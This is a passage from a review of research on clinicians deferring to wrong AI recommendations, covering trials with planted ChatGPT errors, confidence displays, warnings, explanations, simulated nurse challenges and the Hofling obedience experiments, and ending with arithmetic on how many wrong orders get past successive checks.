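The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations and use their usual reference sources. Three reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

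Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Each flawed recommendation probably did more harm than the 14-point overall loss suggests. If the scores are averages over all six cases, they include three in which both groups received sound advice, so the loss on the three flawed cases would average about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read a flawed recommendation may have lost even more.

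The trial shows that bad AI advice is worse than good AI advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without any advice. The planted errors were also far more common than a hospital should expect from a current model.

A wrong diagnosis is especially hard for pharmacists and nurses to catch. If a physician accepts that a patient has pneumonia when he has a clot in his lung, she may order the right antibiotic at the right dose for pneumonia. The pharmacist and the nurse will both check the dose and find it correct. Only someone who questions the diagnosis can stop the order, and the nurse may have little reason to question it except that the patient doesn't look as she would expect.

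People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as either an AI system's or a human expert's. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This matters for nurses because AI-generated orders usually reach them under a physician's name.

### Whether training is enough

Hospitals often promise to train staff before they introduce an AI tool. The Lahore trial is strong evidence against relying on training alone, since bad advice still misled its physicians after 20 hours of training on this subject. However, Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show how much the course reduced the harm, if at all.

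Lyell and colleagues report that earlier researchers had little success when they tried to reduce automation bias by teaching people about it, letting them see the automation fail, or prompting them to verify its advice. Medical schools are now trying new exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a lecture followed by practice with a chatbot for second-year students, and describes the evidence on automation bias at that stage of training as limited.

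Skill at the task itself seems to offer more protection against wrong suggestions, though not enough. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

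In the German wound experiment, too, people with wound care training agreed with wrong advice less often. Neither experiment assigned training or experience at random, so people with more of either may have differed in other ways. Even so, a hospital with 20 hours for training might do better to teach prescribers about the drugs a tool will recommend than about language models in general, but pharmacists and nurses would still need to check the orders.

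### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the Lahore team's next trial, which tested nudges, a remedy that takes fewer resources than training. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose as before. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in three of the cases.

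Half the physicians saw the advice alone. The others first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, so that they would not expect perfection. Each recommendation then came with a numerical confidence rating and a colored light, which was red for low confidence. The rating was the average from three other language models, each from a different family.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, about half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and aren't strictly comparable. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the result doesn't show whether the light or the opening accuracy figure raised their scores.

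The design probably makes the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, so the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, the others may make it too, because language models are trained on much of the same text. All three might then approve the wrong drug, and the prescriber would see a green light beside it.

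A hospital would have to run three extra models for every recommendation, and prescribers would have more to read. A prescriber might also reject sound advice because of a red light. The 7.6-point gain is an average across good and bad recommendations, so some sound advice could have been wrongly rejected even though the average rose. If other models can reliably spot a bad order, the hospital could use them to hold it back before a prescriber sees it.

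### Showing pharmacists how sure the AI is

A single AI system can also display its own uncertainty. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), University of Michigan researchers tested this with 30 licensed American pharmacists, only six of whom worked in hospitals. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a vial with a reference picture and decided whether the right pills were inside. This task checks dispensing rather than the order itself, so a pharmacist who judged every vial correctly could still send out a drug that the physician should never have ordered.

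Each pharmacist checked 100 vials alone and 100 with AI help. For half the pharmacists, the AI showed only whether the pills' imprint, color, shape and scoring matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities the AI assigned to its possible answers. The AI's real accuracy was over 98%, but the researchers selected images so that its advice was right only 79% of the time, because otherwise the pharmacists would have seen too few mistakes.

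The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision.

| | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting them | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting them | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

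The second row matters most for patients but has the weakest evidence. Each pharmacist checked only two vials in which the AI had approved the wrong pills, so each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 such decisions. The group with the uncertainty display got 25 right and the group without it got 23, so the apparent protection is a difference of two decisions.

The drawback is clearer, because it was measured on 60 vials per pharmacist. When the AI correctly approved the right pills, pharmacists who could see its uncertainty rejected about 6% of them, while pharmacists who couldn't see it rejected under 1%. If that gap held in an average American community pharmacy, which dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, the display would cause about 60 unnecessary rechecks a week. A recheck is worth the effort if it stops a wrong drug, but staff who keep finding nothing wrong may stop taking rechecks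 seriously.

Pharmacists with the uncertainty display decided between a quarter of a second and two seconds faster per vial than those with the plainer display. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly told them to reject the right pills, taking 7.6 seconds with the uncertainty display and 9.3 seconds without it. The plainer display did less well on every kind of wrong fill, but it produced slightly more correct decisions over the whole experiment (94.2% against 93.1%) because most of the vials contained the right pills. A pharmacy that judged the two displays by total accuracy would therefore choose the plainer one.

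### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before the AI gives its own. This is meant to make them compare two opinions instead of adjusting the first one they see.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the idea with 153 primary care physicians, who prescribe every day. The physicians diagnosed skin diseases from 12 photographs. Some gave their own answer first and then revised it with the AI's help, while others saw the AI's suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden. The team ran the same task with 320 medical students, and an easier one, telling moles from melanoma, with 623 members of the public.

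Seeing the AI's suggestion first made no significant difference to final accuracy, for physicians or for the public. When the AI was wrong, however, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's later account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, emphasizes that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

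The evidence for that in physicians is weak. The researchers counted a participant as deferential if she was right only on cases where the AI was right. When the AI's suggestion came first with a written explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. The definition also includes people who found the cases hard. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. At that rate, roughly three in four would have misdiagnosed both of two difficult cases even if they had ignored the AI.

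The experiments with clearer results used lay people. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which members of the public in Spain judged the guilt of defendants in invented criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases each, and a fictitious AI system gave the wrong verdict on the third. Participants were less accurate when they saw the wrong verdict before giving their own. The paper also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the advice followed wrong advice less often, but they still followed some of it.

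Judging first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions made physicians more accurate, but suggestions did little once physicians had formed a first idea. People who have committed to an answer may resist a correct suggestion as readily as a wrong one.

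The time needed to record an answer before seeing the AI's depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the scan anyway, so writing down a first impression takes seconds. A prescriber with a pended order would have to choose the drug and dose herself before opening the draft, and would lose much of the time the draft was meant to save. Because Xu's team had everyone answer twice so that both groups put in the same effort, the experiment can't show how much time the extra step adds. A hospital could reasonably require the step for high-risk drugs such as heparin and insulin, but not for routine orders.

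### Warning people about errors

The easiest remedy is to display a sentence on the screen saying that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and sorted images of tissue into healthy and diseased. The disease was fictitious, and the correct answer depended only on whether most cells were dark or light, so participants needed no medical knowledge. The AI always made the same kind of mistake.

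The 175 participants in the first experiment were university students with an average age of 18.5. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. The first two figures are equivalent, but the group told about the errors followed less of the wrong advice. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped.

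The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning reduced mistakes among people who had the AI, but they still made more than people who worked without it. For a task this easy, the best protection was to have no AI advice, though that wouldn't hold for a task where the AI is much better at it than the person.

Each participant also sorted 25 images alone after the AI's help ended. People tended to keep making the mistake they had learned from it, though less so if they had seen a warning. If the same happens to prescribers, a physician who has signed faulty drafts for months might start to write similar orders without any software, and nobody looking at those orders would have reason to suspect AI.

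These results may help explain why the warning in Lyell's experiment had so little effect. The students were told first that the alerts were highly accurate, and only then that they were occasionally wrong. Qazi's nudge also began with an accuracy figure. Judging by the students' results, it might have been better to show the error rate, although Vicente and Matute cite other research in which the wording made no difference.

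A warning takes only a moment to read, but it doesn't identify which order is wrong. If it makes a prescriber doubt all advice equally, she will reject more good advice as well as more bad. Vicente and Matute note that people who see a system fail early can become too reluctant to use it. Prescribers may also dismiss a warning that appears on every order, as staff at UCSF dismissed overdose alerts because they saw so many.

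### Whether explanations help

Highlighting the relevant data didn't protect the nurses and students at Ohio State from wrong predictions. Experiments that gave physicians explanations have had mixed results.

Two experiments tested similar AI systems designed to explain melanoma diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations made clinicians more confident and more trusting but no more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), however, 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Average accuracy could improve because clinicians catch more of the AI's errors or because they accept more of its correct answers, and only catching more errors makes a wrong order less likely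 to get through.

Xu's team gave members of the public correct and wrong AI suggestions, with and without a written explanation from a language model. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with an explanation and 8.6 points without one. Wrong suggestions lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 points without one. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

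Wrong suggestions barely affected the primary care physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." Expertise probably helped, since the medical students deferred more than the physicians on the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could not have fallen much even if wrong suggestions had misled them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experienced prescribers are safe from a persuasive wrong answer.

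The most favorable result comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two forms did not significantly improve accuracy.

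Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes, but their figures don't support this very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right slightly more often (80% of cases against 75%), and radiologists were more willing to accept its correct answers.

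Wider reviews are also discouraging. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them to tell good advice from bad. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations only partly restored their accuracy. Sánchez argues that this is partly because many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction and don't reproduce how the model reached it. A prescriber can therefore find an explanation convincing without learning why the software chose the drug.

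The ranked list was the worst format in Spitzer's experiment, even though it offers alternatives. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the errors at the top of the lists may have been more plausible. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people also stop thinking of a sixth option because the five listed look complete. Software that offers a prescriber a ranked list of treatments could have the same effect, and the nurse would see only the treatment the prescriber picked.

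## Simulations of staff challenging one another

Most of the experiments so far tested one person at a time, usually at a screen. On a ward, a colleague can prevent harm from a prescriber's mistake by noticing it and getting the order changed. Researchers can study this in a simulation, where staff treat a mannequin in a mock hospital room and some of the people around them follow a script. Few simulations have included an AI system, and none appears to have tested whether real nurses speak up about a wrong AI-generated order. Most of the evidence on staff challenging one another comes from research without AI, some of it sixty years old.

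### Six patients with sepsis at Imperial College London

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians on six simulated sepsis patients each. The physician read a handover note and a paper chart, watched a vital signs monitor and could examine the mannequin, while a researcher played the bedside nurse. The physician then chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion.

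Next, a screen showed the doses an AI system recommended, with four kinds of explanation. The physician chose her doses again and could again ask for a senior opinion. Finally, she said whether she would stop the recommended doses if they were about to be given to the patient automatically.

The AI was fictitious, and the researchers had written its recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to build some trust. The researchers told the physicians that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Four of the six cases show how extreme the unsafe doses were (noradrenaline is in micrograms per kilogram per minute):

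| Patient | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with pneumonia and very low blood pressure | Fluid 900 ml/hour, no noradrenaline | Fluid 40 ml/hour, no noradrenaline |
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection | Fluid 70 ml/hour, noradrenaline 0.09 | Fluid 5 ml/hour, noradrenaline 0.75 |
| Man of 63 after surgery for a perforated bowel, already on noradrenaline 0.34 | Fluid 236 ml/hour, noradrenaline 0.38 | Fluid 20 ml/hour, no noradrenaline |
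| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | Fluid 30 ml/hour, noradrenaline 0.02 | Fluid 278 ml/hour, noradrenaline 0.47 |

The 38 physicians completed 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. In about seven more unsafe trials, the physician would have let the recommendation through but asked for a senior opinion. Including those, physicians stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

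The paper's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians also asked for a senior opinion in 36% of the safe trials, so a comparable figure for safe advice would be higher than 29%. The 92% also depends on the senior colleague rejecting the unsafe dose, but no such colleague took part. The senior physicians in the experiment stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations they saw, and at that rate they would have caught about six of the seven.

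Physicians wanted a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any AI recommendation and in 57% after an unsafe one, so the AI did not prompt many of the requests. Juniors, who had less than five years' experience in intensive care, asked much more often than seniors (70% against 28%). Juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, a difference that was not significant. Asking for help may have made up for inexperience, but it took only a word in the simulation, whereas at night it can mean waking someone.

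Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient. Festor and colleagues asked outside specialists to confirm that the cases were credible. They designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, so the 83% is hard to apply to ordinary errors. A heparin dose 2.2 times too high, as in the worked example, would be much less obvious than noradrenaline at eight times the safe dose.

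Advice can also change an order without the prescriber accepting it. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the recommendation. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. For the 84-year-old woman, an extra 0.08 would nearly double the safe dose. These averages combine physicians who rejected the advice with those who accepted it, but some may have rejected the AI's dose and still moved their own towards it. A nurse would then receive an order that looked like the physician's independent choice.

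The design also removed a check that nurses normally provide. Intensive-care physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. Festor and colleagues had the physicians prescribe exact doses because AI systems of this kind do so in their recommendations. If hospitals adopt such systems, nurses may have less say in the dose.

### Where the physicians looked

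The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Physicians made about 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe (962 against 704), almost entirely because they looked longer at the recommendation.

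The physicians didn't look significantly more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Explanations averaged 94 fixations each with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 people were too few to detect a difference, so the result is weak evidence that physicians ignore explanations when advice is bad. However, physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask clinicians whether explanations help.

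Physicians also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they weren't trying to work out why the advice might be wrong. But the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they didn't need to reread the chart to reject a dose eight times the safe amount. Subtler errors can often be found only by going back to the data.

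### What the nurse argued

In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse had three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision about whether to stop the recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians (95%) kept their decision. The other two, both juniors, had planned to stop the unsafe recommendation but then accepted it.

The nurse did not always take the AI's side, although those two changes could suggest that she did. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, contains two scripts for the nurse, and the physician's answer determined which one she used.

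If the physician planned to stop the unsafe recommendation, the nurse defended it. "But hasn't this AI seen thousands more patients than we have?" she asked. She also asked what the point of new technology was if they didn't use it, and how vulnerable they would be if the family learned they had gone against the AI. If the physician planned to allow the recommendation, the nurse argued against it. She asked how they knew the AI had seen a patient like this one, whether they understood how it was made, and how vulnerable they would be if they had followed a computer instead of their own judgement.

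The 5% therefore combines attempts to talk physicians into a mistake with attempts to talk them out of one. Neither version of the paper reports how many physicians heard each script. If physicians stopped 83% of the recommendations in these trials too, about 32 heard the nurse argue for the AI's recommendation and about six heard the nurse argue against it. The nurse would have talked two of the 32 into a mistake and none of the six out of one. Six physicians are too few to show that a nurse's objection has no effect. Even if such objections persuaded a third of physicians, they would fail with all six about 9% of the time.

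The nurse also never mentioned the patient. Both scripts contain only general remarks about technology and blame, and the legal worry appears in both because it can support either side. Dana, by contrast, told the resident that the order assumed 150 kilograms and the patient weighed 68, which gave him something to look up. The simulation doesn't show how often physicians would have changed their minds if the nurse had said that the patient's heart valves were leaking and the proposed treatment could fill her lungs with fluid.

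The study also didn't test whether nurses speak up. The nurse was a researcher whose script required her to challenge every physician at a set moment, so she couldn't miss the error or stay silent because the physician looked too busy. The simulation does suggest that a colleague can persuade a physician to reverse a correct decision. Hart's charge nurse also pressed him to follow the software, but he refused. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the system's benefits, limits and legal position might have protected the two juniors, but they haven't tested one.

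### Telephone orders in 1966 and 1977

The best-known experiment on whether nurses carry out a wrong order did not involve a computer. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a researcher telephone 22 nurses on night duty, introduce himself as Dr. Smith and order 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten for a patient. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign for the drug when he arrived in ten minutes. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* lists the grounds the nurses had for refusing: they had never met the caller, hospital rules barred telephone orders for medication, the drug was not on the ward's stock list and the dose was double the limit.

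Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. A hidden observer stopped each of them before the drug, a harmless placebo, reached the patient. In interviews, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that physicians often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused.

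Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison has limits because most of the 33 were students, they worked at a different hospital, and nobody was waiting on the phone. Still, it is a good reason not to treat nurses' predictions about their own behavior as evidence of how they act.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the telephone call with 18 nurses. This time the caller used the name of a physician the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them, and they could talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. Because all three conditions changed at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Both samples were also small, and nurses' views of physicians had changed in the decade between the two studies.

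| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A physician the nurses had never met | A real physician's name they knew |
| Drug | Invented and unfamiliar | Valium |
| Colleagues to consult | None at hand | Available |
| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

A nurse may receive an AI-generated order in circumstances like those of either experiment. On her own unit, she usually knows the prescriber named on the order, gives the drug often, and has colleagues nearby. A nurse covering an unfamiliar unit at night may have none of these advantages. The UCSF nurse knew the antibiotic, but she was working on an unfamiliar floor and the person she thought of asking was busy. An AI-generated order also gives a nurse fewer formal grounds for refusal than Hofling's nurses had, because it arrives through the proper channel with a signature and often a pharmacist's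 approval.

The nurses who never noticed the dose and the nurses who noticed it but deferred need different help. Training in how to challenge a physician doesn't help a nurse who hasn't read the label. For those who did notice, JoVE, a video journal, cites a 1995 study in which Krackow and Blass found that nurses who defied an inappropriate order and nurses who complied differed in how much personal responsibility they took for it. Software could weaken a nurse's sense of responsibility if the nurse believes that the physician, the pharmacist and the machine have already taken responsibility.

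### Hierarchy in later simulations

In modern simulations, the rate of deference falls between those two results. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 experiment by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams resuscitated a simulated child and a senior physician, who was in on the experiment, ordered the wrong drug for the heart rhythm. Half the teams followed the order. Each team included several people who could have objected, so having more people present helped less than their number would suggest. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the physician behaved more hierarchically, although the researchers did not assign that behaviour at random.

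In another experiment, Violato and colleagues had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watch a senior anesthesiologist, played by an actor, repeatedly fail to place a breathing tube. Thirty-eight of them challenged him directly. The researchers warn in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* that the actors came across as dismissive rather than commanding, and the staff who ran the sessions wondered whether this had made it easier to object. Students with more to think about challenged the anesthesiologist more often, which the researchers hadn't expected.

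Rank can silence people even when they know it is pretend. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of doctors training in obstetrics in Ottawa, a more senior trainee played a supervising physician who endorsed a wrong decision. The participants knew the supervisor's real rank, but all of them described the hierarchy as a real obstacle. One said she stayed silent because the other doctor was staff and she was in a training program. Another assumed that the supervisor had the experience to justify the decision, much as half of Hofling's nurses had.

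Reviews of speaking up agree that hierarchy discourages it, though they rely mostly on self-reports. According to Simply Psychology, a 2016 synthesis by Morrow and colleagues combined 11 interview studies, covering 504 health workers in total, and found that power differences discouraged them from raising safety concerns. A 2019 review by Noort and colleagues covered 48 studies in fields from hospitals to mountaineering and identified 256 factors that affect whether people speak up, so a hospital is unlikely to solve the problem by changing only one.

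Having allies appears to be among the more important factors. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reanalysed 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were severe electric shocks. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Pressure from other people to disobey was one of eight factors that affected this rate. This fits Rank and Jacobson's result and supports asking a pharmacist or charge nurse early, rather than after a nurse has tried alone to persuade the prescriber and failed.

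### Training people to speak up

Training can change what staff do in a simulation, at least soon afterwards. In *Improvements in Teamwork During Neonatal Resuscitation After Interprofessional TeamSTEPPS Training* (Sawyer and colleagues, 2013), nurses challenged a physician's incorrect drug order in 38% of simulated resuscitations before the training and 77% after it. The study was small and had no untrained comparison group. The staff had also done a similar simulation before the training, so some may have been expecting an error the second time.

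A randomised trial was less encouraging. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Raemer and colleagues assigned 71 practising anesthesiologists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first spoke up no more than those who had not yet taken it. The participants were qualified physicians, with more standing than nurses, so low rank alone can't explain the result.

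The evidence on patients also conflicts. In the trial with the strongest design, Nielsen and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care in Labor and Delivery*, randomly assigned 15 hospitals to train their maternity staff in a forerunner of TeamSTEPPS or to carry on as before. Across more than 28,000 deliveries, mothers and babies did no better in the trained hospitals. One measure of the staff's work did improve. In emergencies, trained staff began a cesarean 21 minutes after deciding on it, compared with 33 minutes in the other hospitals.

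By contrast, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily and colleagues compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. The program taught staff to challenge one another over safety risks, but it also introduced checklists, briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. The hospitals also weren't randomly assigned to the training. Speaking up may have prevented some deaths, but the study can't show how many.

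The senior person's behavior may matter more than the junior person's training. It can foster psychological safety, a shared belief that people can raise a concern without humiliation or punishment. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged their questions during a simulated operation. When a staged error followed, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. These students had just met the surgeon, whereas a nurse may have years of experience with a colleague that one friendly sentence won't undo. But the difference is much larger than Raemer's workshop achieved, and encouraging questions takes the prescriber no real effort. A physician who signs AI-drafted orders could tell the nurses at the start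 of a shift that the tool makes mistakes and that she wants a call about any dose that looks odd.

### Simulations with a working AI system

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive-care nurses and physicians, in 45 teams of four, at a Swiss teaching hospital for *Human-AI teaming*. Each team treated a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, using a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. Everyone had worked with this ventilator for at least six months. The researchers coded 9,850 actions and remarks and looked at what directly followed each one.

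In the teams that treated the patient better, people voiced doubts right after consulting the ventilator's data more often than chance would predict. The weaker teams showed no such pattern. After someone had asked a colleague for information, people in both groups voiced doubts less often than expected, though in the weaker teams this result fell just short of statistical significance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can point to the machine, because the objection is then less personal.

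Part of this has a simpler explanation. The analysis counted only the next action, and colleagues usually answer when asked a question. The better teams also didn't voice significantly more doubts overall. Most importantly, the ventilator's readings were correct, so it was useful for staff to cite them when challenging one another. If pointing to a machine makes it easier to object, it may also make it easier to dismiss a nurse who objects to what the machine recommends.

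*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent simulation, in which 12 experienced pediatric diabetes specialists each led a team treating a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They could consult a GPT-4 chatbot that had the current guidelines. The chatbot reproduced the guidelines correctly, but the specialists had to enter precise data and then sift and verify long answers while the child was deteriorating. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the chatbot −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability.

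Monzani and colleagues conclude that the AI added to the specialists' mental load, though they base this on observation and interviews, with no comparison team working without the chatbot. Their study didn't test whether anyone on the team challenged the chatbot's advice or the leader's. It does show a practical difficulty in relying on colleagues to catch AI errors in an emergency, since they have little attention to spare for checking.

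Staff get almost no training in challenging one another over wrong AI-generated orders. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, write that simulation teachers still treat AI as a tool for running exercises rather than as part of the team in them. They add that the standard scoring tools for teamwork don't measure how well people decide when to override AI. They want exercises that expose staff to deliberate AI errors. A hospital could do this cheaply by adding a wrong AI-drafted dose to an exercise it already runs, with a real nurse at the bedside, and recording whether the nurse notices, whom the nurse tells and what the prescriber does.

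*The AI Colleague*, an August 2026 paper on medical education, proposes extending the two-challenge rule to AI, so that questioning the software becomes as routine as questioning a senior colleague's plan. The aim is sensible, but the nurse must still take her concern to the prescriber, so she still faces the difficulty of questioning a senior colleague.

### How many wrong orders get past three checks

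Suppose a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 10% of wrong orders, and one person missing an order doesn't make the next more likely to miss it. Then 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.1%, of wrong orders reach the patient. Now suppose the pharmacist and the nurse trust the same AI output as the prescriber, and each miss half of the wrong orders that reach them. Then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5%, reach the patient, which is 25 times as many.

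| Wrong orders remaining | Independent checks | Later checks trust the same output |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After the prescriber | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the pharmacist | 100 | 500 |
| After the nurse | 10 | 250 |

These rates are invented, but the calculation shows why testing each person separately can mislead a hospital. A pharmacist who catches 90% of a random set of wrong orders may catch far fewer of those a prescriber has already missed, because these are harder to spot and carry the prescriber's signature. The hospital needs to know how many of the wrong orders missed by the prescriber are also missed by the pharmacist.

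To stop a wrong order, a nurse has to notice it, speak up and get the prescriber to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so even a careful nurse would fail to stop about half of wrong orders. Raising any one step to 100% would raise the overall rate to 64%. Better training in speaking up therefore has a limited effect if nurses don't notice the error or prescribers don't listen.

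Making one check independent helps more than adding another person who trusts the same output. In the second column, a fourth person who also missed half would reduce the 250 remaining wrong orders to 125. If the nurse's check were independent instead, and she missed only 10% of the 500 wrong orders that reached her, 50 would remain.

More checks also delay more correct orders. If three people each independently question 5% of the correct orders they see, together they will delay about 14% of them. The physicians at Imperial stopped 29% of safe recommendations, although sepsis treatment leaves more room for disagreement than most prescriptions do. These delays are another reason to reserve the most demanding checks for high-risk drugs.

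## Observations of hospital alerts and intercepted errors

Hospital record systems log every alert and, less reliably, how staff responded, so they can provide some real figures in place of those invented miss rates. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis alerts and drug errors that someone caught in time, and very little concerns AI-drafted orders.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

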